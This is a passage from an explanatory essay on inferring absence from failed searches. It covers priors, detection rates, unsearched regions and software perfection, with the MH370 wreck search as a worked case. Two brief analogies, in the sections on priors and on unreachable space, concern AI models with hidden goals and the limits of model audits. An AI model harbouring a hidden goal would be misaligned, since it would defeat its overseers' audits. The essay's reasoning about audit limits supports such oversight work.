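Researchers can also raise the detection rate by combining methods. *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability* applies the same formula to Mediterranean amphibians, first for night-time call counts alone and then for combinations of two and three methods. When a rat arrived on Great Mercury Island in New Zealand, managers supplemented their network of fixed detection devices with more around the place where it had appeared. Kim, Corson and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid eradication assessment (REA)*, found that a trained rodent-detection dog improved confidence in the rat's absence more than anything else.

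Adding more detection devices may not raise confidence by much. *Optimizing Confirmation of Invasive Species Eradication with Rapid Eradication Assessment* (2016) simulates the monitoring of islands for surviving rodents. The spacing between devices considerably affected the estimated probability of success only when it was below 60 metres.

Planners can also reduce the testing required by assuming an easier target. In the tuberculosis campaign, going from 90% to 95% confidence would require testing 53% of the possums in a zone if only one animal might still be infected. Nugent and colleagues explain that managers now assume at least two infected animals, which reduces the testing by about 40%. They justify this by arguing that the disease is likely to die out in such sparse populations. Because the tests are no better, the reduction is justified only if that argument holds.

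### Planned and expected effort

The budget formula gives the effort a searcher must be prepared to spend. The average effort is lower, because a search that finds the target stops early. For example, Stone and colleagues report that after four failed searches, the 2011 search found the Air France wreckage within a week.

Suppose a searcher plans a total coverage of Z. If the target is absent, the searcher spends all of it. If the target is present, the searcher reaches a coverage of u only if the search has not yet found anything, which has probability e^(−u). Adding up these probabilities from 0 to Z gives an average of 1 − e^(−Z). Weighting the two cases by their prior probabilities gives

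expected coverage = (1 − p)Z + p(1 − e^(−Z))

The table applies this to a target confidence of 99%.

| Prior probability of presence | Planned coverage | Expected coverage | Expected as a share of planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 1.61 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 3.21 | 2.76 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 4.60 | 2.79 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 6.79 | 1.58 | 23% |

A searcher who starts out 90% sure that the target is present must plan for more than twice as much work as the searcher in the running example, but on average does much less, because most of these searches find the target, which takes about one unit of coverage on average. In the running example, for 99.9% confidence that the target is absent, the planned coverage is 5.52 and the expected coverage is 4.62.

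Once confidence is high, the chance of finding the target early barely lowers the expected effort. A searcher going from 99% to 99.9% confidence plans to use 2.31 units of effort and expects to use 2.30. Anyone who ends up reporting that the target is absent has used all the planned effort, however low the expected effort was.

The average length of a search also matters to whoever pays for it. Malaysia agreed to pay Ocean Infinity $70 million if it found the wreckage and nothing otherwise. With the invented figures above, a search planned to reach 99% confidence that the wreckage is absent would last at most 90 days and 77 on average, and would have a 19% chance of finding the wreckage. Malaysia's expected payment would be about $13 million. If the search failed, the company would pay the whole cost of showing that the wreckage was probably somewhere else.

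### What the constant price assumes

Each added nine of confidence takes the same effort only if every unit of coverage multiplies the miss probability by the same factor, however long the search has gone on. For this to hold when coverage grows in proportion to effort, the detection rate must be known and constant. The search must be able to reach every place the target could be, and it must spread its effort evenly at random. The target must not arrive or leave during the search, and there must be no false alarms. If the searcher is unsure of the detection rate, each nine takes more effort than the last, because a long run of failures also suggests that the rate is low.

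The looks must also be independent. Surveys of ponds for flatwoods salamander larvae may not be, because a drought can spoil every survey in the same year. *Using historical dip net data to infer absence of flatwoods salamanders* reports that the median probability of detection reached 99% after six surveys in one year, but the lower bound, which reflects the dry years, was still below 90% after ten. More surveys in the same year could not reliably raise detection above 95%, so the researchers concluded that they needed surveys from several years to judge whether the species was present.

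The assumptions become harder to satisfy as the required confidence rises. Suppose a searcher starts with a prior of 0.2 and wants to reduce the probability of presence to one in a billion, the figure in the aircraft limit. The formula gives a coverage of 19.3, only six times the coverage needed for 99% confidence. At that coverage, the miss probability should be four in a billion. But if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the equipment was too faulty to detect anything throughout the search, the true miss probability is about 250 times higher.

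## How much depends on the prior, and can it be avoided?

A searcher who starts with a prior probability of 0.2 that the target is present needs 3.21 units of coverage to reach 99% confidence that it is absent. A colleague who starts with a prior of 0.5 needs 4.60, so their disagreement about the prior amounts to a difference of 1.39 units of coverage.

### What a different prior costs

In the formula for confidence of absence, the prior odds multiply e^(−z), so one can move them into the exponent:

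C = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z − z₀))), where z₀ = ln[p/(1 − p)]

The prior p appears only in z₀, so changing it shifts the S-shaped curve along the effort axis without changing its shape. With p = 0.5, z₀ is 0, and with p = 0.2 it is −1.39. A searcher who starts with a prior of 0.2 is in the same position as one who started at even odds and has already done 1.39 units of unsuccessful searching.

| Prior probability of presence | Coverage for 95% | Coverage for 99% | Coverage for 99.9% |
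|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 2.40 | 4.71 |
| 0.2 | 1.56 | 3.21 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 2.94 | 4.60 | 6.91 |
| 0.9 | 5.14 | 6.79 | 9.10 |
| 0.99 | 7.54 | 9.19 | 11.50 |

Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 2.20 units to the effort needed to reach any given level of confidence, slightly less than it takes to go from 99% to 99.9%. Even someone who starts out 99% sure that the target is present needs only 9.19 units to become 99% confident that it is absent, which is less than three times the budget in the running example.

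Two people who watch the same search stay the same distance apart in log-odds, because each failure subtracts the same amount from both. If the first starts with a 10% probability that the target is present and the second with 50%, then after five units of coverage their probabilities are 0.07% and 0.67%. The gap has shrunk from 40 percentage points to less than one, but the second person's odds are still nine times the first's. If a missed target would cost a billion dollars, the first would calculate an expected loss of $0.7 million and the second $6.7 million.

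### Why absence needs its own share of probability

These calculations give the claim "nothing is there" its own probability, 1 − p, before the search begins. A common way of analysing clean results omits this step and treats the unknown as a rate, such as the share of patients who react badly to a drug, with the prior spread smoothly over all rates from 0 to 1.

Laplace's rule of succession comes from spreading the prior probability evenly over all possible rates. If all n trials so far have gone the same way, the next one will too with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 300 clean trials, the next is clean with probability 301/302, or 99.7%. But Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) point out in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* that the same rule gives zero probability to every future trial being clean. The chance that the next m trials are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After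 300 clean trials, that is 50% for the next 300 and 9% for the next 3,000, and it approaches zero as m grows. A rate of exactly zero is a single point on a continuous scale, so a smooth prior gives it zero probability, which no evidence can raise.

A finite population helps only if the trials cover most of it. Zabell (1989) recounts the philosopher C. D. Broad's result that if the first m balls drawn from an urn of n balls are all black, the probability that all n are black is (m + 1)/(n + 1), roughly the fraction drawn. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city where none of the residents questioned has reported a burglary. By Broad's formula, the probability that there were no burglaries is about 99% if 99% of the residents have answered, and about 10% if 10% have.

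A smooth prior does provide an upper bound on the rate. If the rate is q, n trials all come out clean with probability (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3/n, or 1% for 300 clean trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this bound, known as the rule of three, to surgeons who report no complications. Laplace's evenly spread prior gives almost the same bound, 3/(n + 1).

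In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that does allow for exact absence. It follows from putting half the prior probability on a rate of exactly zero and spreading the other half evenly over rates from 0 to 1. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* gives the probability that the next trial is clean, after n clean trials, as (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 3)/(n + 2). The probability that every future trial will be clean is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is what Laplace's rule gives for the next trial alone. After 300 clean trials, it is 99.7%.

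The running example puts a larger lump, 0.8, on absence. Suppose that a target, if present, shows up in 1% of trials. The chance that all 300 trials miss it is then 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so 300 clean trials raise confidence of absence from 80% to 98.8%. The rule of three uses nearly the same arithmetic, since a target with a 1% rate would go unseen in 300 trials about 5% of the time. Without the lump, however, we can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%, and the probability of exact absence stays at zero.

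The form of the prior can decide whether failed searches ever become convincing evidence that the target is absent. *Modeling the search for rare events*, a thesis that uses Sasquatch as its example, treats searches as draws from an urn and compares two priors. If every draw fails, the expected value goes to zero under one prior but not the other, and only the first lets the searcher be confident that there is no Sasquatch.

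### When "none" is a real possibility

A wreck may not be in the search area, and a pond may have no salamanders. Exact absence is plausible in such cases, so the prior should give it some probability. Side effects of drugs are different, because there may always be some patient who reacts. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a drug isn't free of a side effect merely because nobody in the trials had it. It is therefore sensible to conclude that the side effect is rarer than 1 in 100, but usually not that it never happens. An AI model's hidden goal may be more like the wreck, since it could be entirely absent, while the model's occasional bad answers may be more like side effects, which can be very rare but still occur.

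Both cases can occur in one building. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) describe the two reactor shutdown systems at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this code was correct, so the requirement was that the system fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler, and it might have no design faults.

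Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, think that large telephone switching programs and popular word processors have a negligible chance of being free of defects. They find a claim of perfection plausible for a short program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, if its makers have checked it very carefully. A claim that a program is free of one type of failure can also be plausible if a formal proof rules that type out. In both cases, there is a specific reason why the failures in question might never occur, however many trials are run.

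Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues take a middle course in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. They work with "quasi-perfect" software, which is close enough to perfect for certain practical purposes. The lump of prior probability then covers every rate too small to matter, so the searcher no longer has to believe in a rate of exactly zero.

### Software that may contain no faults

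The lump matters in practice to engineers. Bertolino and Strigini consider a critical system in a car model whose cars make three billion trips in total. If the system fails on average once in a billion trips, there is only a 5% chance that no car ever suffers a failure. But if the software has a 90% probability of containing no relevant faults, the chance of no failures is at least 90%, however many trips the cars make.

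Littlewood and Rushby use the same idea for a pair of systems like those at Sizewell. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in a thousand, and the probability that the backup has a fault is 0.2. They assume the worst case, in which a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. The probability that both fail on a demand is then at most 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary systems would be wrong, because a demand that defeats one is more likely to be hard and so to defeat the other. Multiplication works here because a fault in the backup is a property of its whole design, so its presence doesn't change the probability that a particular demand will defeat the main system. Littlewood and Rushby also add an allowance for mistakes common to both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, and suggest 1 in 100,000. An assessor therefore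 has to supply three numbers instead of a complete joint distribution.

To update the probability of perfection after clean tests, an assessor also needs a prior over the failure rates that faulty software might have. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) doubt that assessors can state one. They ask only for the probability that the software is perfect and the probability that its failure rate exceeds a chosen value. Of the priors that fit both answers, they use the one that gives the lowest probability of perfection after testing.

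Suppose an assessor assigns a probability of 0.8 to perfection, 0.15 to failure rates above 1%, and the remaining 0.05 to rates in between. After 300 clean tests, the worst-case probability of perfection is 93.3%, and further testing can't raise it above 94.1%. The worst prior places the 0.05 on rates so close to zero that tests can't distinguish them from perfection.

Zhao and his colleagues consider this too pessimistic and propose discarding priors that no reasonable assessor would hold. In one example, the assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect and assigns a 5% probability to failure rates above one in a thousand. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case probability that the program is perfect is 94.7%. It rises to 99.3% if the assessor accepts only smooth, single-peaked priors from one standard family, an increase that comes entirely from restricting the priors.

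Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, need even less, only the probability of perfection, but they estimate something different, the chance that the software will get through its next demands without failing. With a probability of perfection of 0.8 and 300 clean tests, their method gives at least a 94.4% chance that the next 300 demands are clean too. The worst case is a failure rate of about 0.25%, which is low enough for the tests to miss but high enough to cause failures later.

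They also warn against the obvious way to express ignorance, treating all failure rates of faulty software as equally likely. This assumption looks pessimistic, since it implies that faulty software fails half the time on average, but it makes a short clean run seem to clear the software, because software that bad would almost certainly have failed within a few tests. In the same example, this assumption gives a 99.96% chance that the next 300 demands are clean, so the chance of a failure is less than a hundredth of the worst-case figure.

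Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and others have developed this worst-case reasoning, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that no prior is conservative for every purpose, because the worst one depends on the claim and on the results so far. They also show that an assessor with an evenly spread prior needs 4,602 clean tests to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands, while an assessor with one of their worst-case priors needs 46,861.

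### Where a prior can come from

The best source for a prior is a record of comparable cases. If three similar cases have come up before and none contained the target, the rule of succession gives the next one a 1/5 probability of containing it, which is the prior in the running example. The rule is more defensible here than for exact absence, because here it estimates how common such targets are. The result still depends on the starting assumption. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the version that follows from the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, which yields 1/8 for the same three cases. Starting from 1/5 instead of 1/8 means the search needs 0.56 more units of coverage to reach the same confidence that the target is absent.

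Good records of earlier programs are rare. Bertolino and Strigini note that a company has usually made too few similar programs, and that the similarity is too weak, to support a high probability of perfection. It is also not known for certain which of the old programs were perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) point out in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* that the evidence is at best a long period of operation without failure. Every base rate for absence has this weakness, because the earlier cases were also searches that found nothing.

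Expert judgement can supply the prior, but Strigini and Povyakalo trust it only where experts make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A specialist in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

One objection is that none of these sources exists for a target without precedent, so any prior is invented. Statisticians sometimes respond with a "noninformative" prior, meant to have little influence on the result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that this fails when the count is zero. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The 95% upper bound on the risk ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which noninformative prior the analyst picks. Doctors already know that the old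 agent harms about 0.15% of patients, and Winkler and his colleagues would build the prior around that figure, which gives an upper bound of 0.11%.

They also object to choosing a pessimistic number to be safe, because it can make a diagnosis look less worrying. When Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, about 13,000 babies had already tested negative, all correctly. The rule of three gives a cautiously high rate of false alarms, which implies only about a 2% chance that she had the disorder. With the authors' best estimate of the rate, the chance was 5.3%.

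### Reporting a search without a single prior

An investigator who doesn't want to choose a prior can report only the likelihood ratio. After a coverage of 3, the odds of presence are about a twentieth of what they were before the search. From that, a reader with a prior of 0.2 can calculate a confidence of absence of 98.8%, and a reader with a prior of 0.9 gets 69.1%. This keeps the search evidence separate from prior beliefs, although the ratio still depends on a detection rate that may be uncertain.

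But we can't tell from the likelihood ratio alone, or from a detection probability alone, whether the target is probably absent. Bertolino and Strigini call the confidence levels used in software testing inadequate for deciding whether to accept a program, because those levels leave out the prior.

Another option is to report the prior at which the conclusion would flip. For a required confidence C, the highest prior that still supports a verdict of absence, p*, satisfies

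p*/(1 − p*) = e^z × (1 − C)/C

After a coverage of 3, any prior up to 0.17 gives at least 99% confidence that the target is absent, so readers only need to judge whether their prior is above or below 0.17. This is little help in the running example, because its prior of 0.2 is just above the limit and few people could justify choosing 0.2 over 0.17. After a coverage of 5, the limit rises to 0.60, and someone who is unsure whether the prior should be 0.1 or 0.4 can still conclude with 99% confidence that the target is absent.

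The investigator can also calculate the result for a range of priors. The table uses priors from 0.1 to 0.5 and shows the three ways of reporting alongside the result for p = 0.2.

| Coverage (z) | Likelihood ratio | Highest prior for a 95% verdict | Highest prior for a 99% verdict | C if p = 0.2 | C for priors from 0.5 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 91.6% | 73.1% to 96.1% |
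| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 96.7% | 88.1% to 98.5% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 98.8% | 95.3% to 99.4% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 99.5% | 98.2% to 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 99.8% | 99.3% to 99.9% |

Salako and Muhammad distinguish two uses of such a range. A robust analysis measures how much the prior matters by the gap between the ends, which here is 23 percentage points after one unit of coverage and less than one point after five. A conservative analysis tests whether the worst end is good enough. By that standard, 99% confidence takes 4.60 units of coverage, 43% more than the 3.21 needed with a prior of 0.2.

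Someone still has to choose the upper end of the range, and for an unprecedented target that choice is nearly as hard to defend as a single prior. But setting an upper end is a weaker claim than setting a single prior, and searchers can calculate in advance how much more searching a higher upper end would require. If the range extends to 1, no amount of searching is enough.

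## What if part of the space is never searched, or is searched unevenly?

Confidence that the target is absent stalls if the target could be somewhere the search never reaches. As with a prior of 1, no amount of searching can overcome this. Sonar cannot detect a target behind an underwater ridge, however often the ship repeats the same track. The formulas so far also assume even effort, but a search that can reach everywhere may still concentrate most of its effort on a few places.

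### The ceiling on confidence

The reachable share, s, is the probability that a target, if present, is one the search could ever detect, given its kind and location. In the running example, 20 of 100 lakes hold the target. If s is 0.8, the target is out of reach in 4 of those 20 lakes. A perfect search of everything within reach finds the other 16. The search has then found nothing in 84 lakes, 4 of which hold the target. Confidence of absence for each of those 84 lakes is 80/84, or 95.2%, and more searching cannot raise it.

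An imperfect search can miss a present target either because the target is out of reach, with probability 1 − s, or because the target is within reach and the search overlooks it, with probability s·e^(−z). Here z is the coverage of the reachable part. Confidence of absence becomes

C = (1 − p) / (1 − p + p(1 − s + s·e^(−z)))

As z grows, e^(−z) goes to zero and C approaches its ceiling:

highest possible C = (1 − p) / (1 − ps)

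The table shows how the curve flattens for p = 0.2.

| Coverage of the reachable part (z) | C if s = 1 | C if s = 0.96 | C if s = 0.8 | C if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 92.8% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 94.3% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 98.6% | 94.9% | 88.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 98.9% | 95.1% | 88.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 88.9% |

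If a search can reach only a share s of the possibilities, it can never add more than −ln(1 − s) to the log-odds of absence. For s = 0.8 this limit is 1.61, so an endless search of four-fifths of the possibilities provides as much evidence as 1.61 units of coverage spread over all of them.

Rearranging the ceiling gives the smallest reachable share that allows a required confidence:

s = 1 − [(1 − p)/p] × [(1 − C)/C]

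In the running example, 99% confidence requires a reachable share, s, of at least 0.96, and 99.9% requires at least 0.996. For each additional nine of confidence, the unreachable share must be about a tenth as large. A search that barely meets the minimum also needs far more effort than one that can reach the whole space. Reaching 99% takes 3.21 units of coverage if the whole space is reachable, 3.87 if s is 0.98, and 7.77 if s is 0.96.

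The prior matters more when unsearched space limits how confident a searcher can become. If the whole space can be searched, a higher prior only adds a fixed amount to the effort needed. With s = 0.8, confidence that the target is absent can rise to 99.0% from a prior of p = 0.05, but no higher than 83.3% from p = 0.5.

Whether a searcher should add effort or widen the reach depends on the coverage so far. With s = 0.8 and a coverage of 1, confidence is 89.0%. A second unit of coverage raises it to 92.8%, compared with 91.6% from bringing every possible target within reach at a coverage of 1. At a coverage of 3, widening the reach is the better choice, because 83% of the remaining probability of presence belongs to targets that another pass over the same ground cannot detect. A fourth unit of coverage would add only 0.6 percentage points of confidence, the same gain as extending the reach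 from 80% to just under 83%.

Searching the parts of a space that a method cannot reach usually requires a different instrument or method. Someone must also notice the gap, which positive controls may not reveal. For example, sonar can detect a test buoy in open water and still miss anything in places its beam cannot enter. Likewise, if a model audit's methods could never reveal certain kinds of hidden goal, repeating them can raise confidence that the model has no hidden goal only up to a limit.

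### Several places with different coverage

An unreachable region is the extreme case of uneven effort, with a coverage of zero. For the general case, divide the space into cells, where cell i has prior probability pᵢ and coverage zᵢ, and the priors of all the cells add up to p. The probability that the whole search finds nothing is

D = 1 − p + p₁e^(−z₁) + p₂e^(−z₂) + ...

The confidence of absence is (1 − p)/D, and the probability that the target is in cell i is pᵢe^(−zᵢ)/D.

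Suppose two cells, A and B, are the same size, each has a prior probability of 0.1 of containing the target, and the searcher has enough effort for three units of coverage in one cell.

| Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Probability in A | Probability in B | Confidence of absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.6% | 11.0% | 88.4% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 7.0% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6% | 4.3% | 94.1% |
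| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 94.7% |

If all the effort goes into A and the target isn't found, the probability that it is in B rises from 10% to 11.0%. The failed search multiplies the probabilities of B and of absence by the same factor, 1.105. Searching only A provides less than half as much evidence of absence as an even split (0.64 against 1.5 in log-odds). Mild unevenness matters much less, and a two-to-one split leaves the probability of absence only 0.6 percentage points lower than an even split does.

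An even split is best here only because the cells are equally likely. If A has a prior of 0.15 and B has 0.05, the searcher should put the first 1.10 units into A, which lowers A's remaining probability to match B's, and then divide the rest equally. Three units spent this way give 95.4% confidence of absence, compared with 94.7% for an even split and 93.3% for searching only A.

This plan uses effort well throughout, but its returns fall even in log-odds because it searches the most likely places first. Effort in a cell raises the log-odds of absence at a rate equal to that cell's share of the remaining probability of presence. Cell A starts with three-quarters of that probability, so the initial rate is 0.75 per unit of effort. By the time the cells are level, the rate has fallen to 0.5. With a hundred cells, it would end at 0.01.

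### The effect on the price of each nine

Searchers often describe the target's location with a circular normal distribution, a bell curve centred on the best guess and equally wide in every direction. The standard deviation, σ, measures its width. If the target is present, it has a 39% chance of being within σ of the centre and an 86% chance of being within 2σ.

For this prior, Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, gives a result from a 1975 textbook by Lawrence Stone, who later worked on the Air France search. If the searcher always puts the next bit of effort where it is most likely to find the target, then

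miss probability = (1 + x)e^(−x), where x = √(K/πσ²)

K is the area effectively swept, and K/πσ² expresses that effort as a multiple of the area of a circle of radius σ. The table gives the effort needed in the running example. The last two columns use different units, so only the proportions within each column are comparable.

| Target confidence | x | Effort with the normal prior (circles) | Effort under the simple law (coverage) |
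|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.86 | 3.5 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 2.93 | 8.6 | 1.56 |
| 99% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 3.21 |
| 99.9% | 7.68 | 59.0 | 5.52 |
| 99.99% | 10.24 | 104.9 | 7.82 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the total effort by about 2.4, compared with 1.7 under the simple law. Each further step also takes more circles: 34 to go from 99% to 99.9%, then 46 to reach 99.99%. The log-odds of absence rise at a rate of 0.5 per circle at the start of the search, but the rate falls to 0.083 at 99% confidence and 0.058 at 99.9%.

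Returns fall because the searched area has to keep growing. At 99% confidence, the searcher has covered a disc of radius 3.2σ, with a coverage of 5 at the centre that tapers to zero at the edge. To reach 99.9%, the searcher has to go over the whole disc again and extend it to 3.9σ. No other allocation of the same effort would give a lower miss probability, so better planning cannot remove these falling returns.

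### When the location prior is wrong

A plan that concentrates on the most likely places depends on the searcher's map of where the target is likely to be. In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, Hong (2026) compares the searcher's own estimate of the chance of detection with the true chance. The subjective probability averages the chance of detection over the map, while the true probability depends only on how much effort went to the spot where the target actually is. Hong assumes that the target exists and that the searcher knows how well the sensor works, so only the map can be wrong.

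In one of Hong's examples, the target is in one of two cells. If the searcher gives cell A a probability of 0.9 and has three units of coverage to allocate, the optimal plan puts 2.6 units into A and 0.4 into B. The subjective detection probability is then 87%, but the true probability is 93% if the target is in A and only 33% if it is in B.

If the target may be absent and the prior probability that it is present is 0.2, the searcher calculates a 96.8% confidence of absence after a failed search. Someone who knew that the target, if present, could only be in B would calculate 85.7% from the same search.

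Spreading the effort evenly protects against this mistake. Hong proves that the two detection probabilities are always equal when the prior is uniform and the sensor works equally well everywhere. In the example, an even split gives a 78% chance of detection in either cell. This lowers expected performance by nine percentage points, but the chance of detection no longer depends on the map.

In the circular normal case, a searcher who has swept 25 circles calculates 99% confidence that the target is absent. If the true standard deviation is twice what the searcher assumed, the miss probability is 38% instead of 4%, and the confidence of absence should be 91.3%. Most of the difference comes from the chance that the target is outside the searched disc.

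When sources conflict, analysts usually merge their maps into one and plan from that. Hong shows that making a separate plan from each map and averaging the plans can give a higher true detection probability. Whether it does depends on where the target is, which limits its value as advice. In the two-cell case, a plan that does better when the target is in A does worse when the target is in B, because it puts less effort there. Hong concludes that nobody can find the plan with the highest true detection probability, because that plan puts all the effort on the target's actual location.

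A long search can make up for a poor map. Hong proves that the true detection probability of the optimal plan approaches 1 as effort grows, provided that the map gives some probability to the target's true location and that enough effort there would make detection certain. This is not true of every plan. In Hong's counterexample, the searcher keeps moving outwards and spends almost no effort at the centre, where the target is, so the true detection probability goes to zero however long the search lasts.

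If the map gives the true location no probability, the optimal plan never searches there, so the location belongs to the unreachable share and the ceiling returns. The theorem also doesn't guarantee speed. In the circular normal case, a target at 4σ from the centre gets no effort until the searcher has swept 64 circles. By then, the calculated confidence of absence is above 99.9%.

### The search for flight MH370

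Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014. Wreckage later washed up on islands in the Indian Ocean and on the African coast, so the aircraft certainly crashed. The wreck may still be absent from any particular stretch of seabed, and each failed search has raised the probability that it lies outside the area searched.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led the first underwater search. Its analysts used the aircraft's automatic satellite messages to draw an arc of possible final positions and give each part a probability. According to the bureau's final report, *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017), ships had searched nearly 120,000 square kilometres by November 2016. This area covered more than 85% of the most probable flight paths, and the ATSB was more than 95% confident that the search would have detected the wreck if it was there.

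As a rough illustration, these figures can be treated as exactly 85% and 95%. The chance that the wreck was in the area and the sonar missed it is then 0.85 × 0.05, or 0.0425, and the chance that it was outside is 0.15. These sum to 0.1925, so the failed search raised the probability that the wreck was outside from 15% to 0.15/0.1925, or 78%. That left a 22% chance that it was in the area already searched. With an 85% prior, 95% confidence that the area was empty would have required a detection probability of 99.1%.

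The ATSB assigned different detection probabilities to different parts of the seabed. A single pass of the towed sonar left about 2% of the area without usable data, mostly because of ridges and steep slopes, and the ATSB gave these gaps a detection probability of zero. Another 2% or so had poor data because of complex terrain, and there it assumed a probability of 70%. It then sent an underwater robot into many of the gaps, and at one large ridge the crews made multiple passes along different lines. This extended the search to areas that repeating the same track would not have reached.

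The failure also changed what investigators believed about the flight. Some autopilot settings would have taken the aircraft to the southern part of the arc, where the ships had searched most thoroughly. In November 2016 the bureau gathered experts to review the evidence. Their report, the ATSB's *MH370* (2016), explains that finding no wreckage there made other settings, and therefore crash sites further north, more probable. Excluding the searched area left two likely zones, one to the north and one to the south, and a study of debris drift then favoured the northern one.

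The experts recommended searching another 25,000 square kilometres, which they wrote "would exhaust all prospective areas". In 2018 Ocean Infinity searched immediately north of the first area. According to the ATSB's *MH370 search overview*, this brought the total area searched to nearly 200,000 square kilometres, but the wreck was still not found.

If a map includes every possible location and a search of all of it finds nothing, the search must have missed the target. Suppose a second search covered the area with the remaining 15% of the probability as thoroughly as the first covered the area with 85%. Both probabilities would shrink by the same factor, so the wreck would again be 85% likely to be in the first area. The Strategist suggested in 2016 that the places first judged most likely might deserve another look.

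The answer changes if the map might be incomplete. If the analysts had set aside 5% of the probability for places off the map, as Chew did with his "rest of the world", that 5% would have grown to 51% after both searches. Gartland (2026), in *Ocean Infinity’s search for MH370 due to resume on December 6*, describes several such sites that independent investigators have proposed, including one far up the arc that nobody has searched. Some investigators doubt the satellite data altogether.

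Ocean Infinity's latest search is close to the example with cells A and B. By January 2026 it had covered 7,571 square kilometres, about half of the new site, Michigan Public reports. Suppose the prior probability that the wreck was in the site was 20%, spread evenly, and that the sonar would detect it 95% of the time. The probability that the wreck is outside the site has then risen from 80% to 88.4%, and the probability that it is in the unsearched half has risen from 10% to 11.0%. More searching in the half already covered could not have raised the probability that the wreck is outside the site above 88.9%.

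In June 2026 Malaysia extended the company's contract by a year so it could search the remaining 7,429 square kilometres, according to ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026). *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370* (Gartland, 2026) reports that the search resumed on 6 December for a total of 60 days at sea. If the company searched the second half as thoroughly as the first and found nothing, confidence that the wreck is not in the site would rise from 88.4% to 98.8%. The second half would add more confidence than the first did, because it would rule out most of the remaining places in the site where the wreck could be.

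## What if the detection rate itself is uncertain?

The last MH370 calculation assumed that the sonar would detect the wreck 95% of the time, which gave 98.8% confidence that the wreck is not at the site. If the true detection rate were 60%, the same empty result would justify only 90.9% confidence. The crew may not know which rate is right, and finding nothing could mean that the sonar is poor or that the wreck is not there.

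Biologists who count the birds and bats killed by wind turbines face the same ambiguity. The US Geological Survey's *Evidence of Absence (EoA) Software and User's Guide* (2017) warns that a count of zero can mean either that the turbines killed nothing or that they killed many animals but scavengers took the carcasses or searchers missed them.

### Averaging over the possible rates

Let λ be the true detection rate divided by the rate the searcher expects, and let z be the coverage that the search would achieve at the expected rate. The true coverage is then λz, and a present target escapes with probability e^(−λz). A searcher who doesn't know λ has to average over its possible values, weighting each by its probability:

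miss probability = average of e^(−λz)

If a sensor's λ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, a search with z = 3 misses a present target 22.3% of the time in the first case and 1.1% in the second, for an average of 11.7%. A sensor with a λ of exactly 1, the mean of the two values, would miss only 5.0%. The average is higher because the miss probability rises by 17 percentage points when λ is 0.5 but falls by only 4 when λ is 1.5.

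If the detection rate λ is uncertain, the average chance of missing a target that is present after search effort z is higher than e^(−λz) calculated at the mean rate, by Jensen's inequality. The curve drops steeply at low rates and flattens at high ones, so a rate below the mean raises the chance of a miss more than a rate equally far above the mean lowers it. Uncertainty about the rate therefore lowers confidence that the target is absent, even if the searcher's estimate is right on average.

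With a prior probability of presence of 0.2, the search changes the probabilities as follows.

| Explanation | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target absent | 80% | 97.2% |
| Target present, sensor poor | 10% | 2.7% |
| Target present, sensor good | 10% | 0.1% |

If the target is present despite the failed search, there is a 95% chance that the sensor is the poor one. But the overall probability of a poor sensor has risen only from 50% to 51.3%, because if the target is absent, both sensors are equally likely to find nothing. For someone who began 90% sure that the target was present, the failed search is stronger evidence of a poor sensor, and the probability of one rises to 73%. That person's confidence that the target is absent reaches only 48.7%, compared with 69.1% if λ were exactly 1.

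### When the rate could be almost anything

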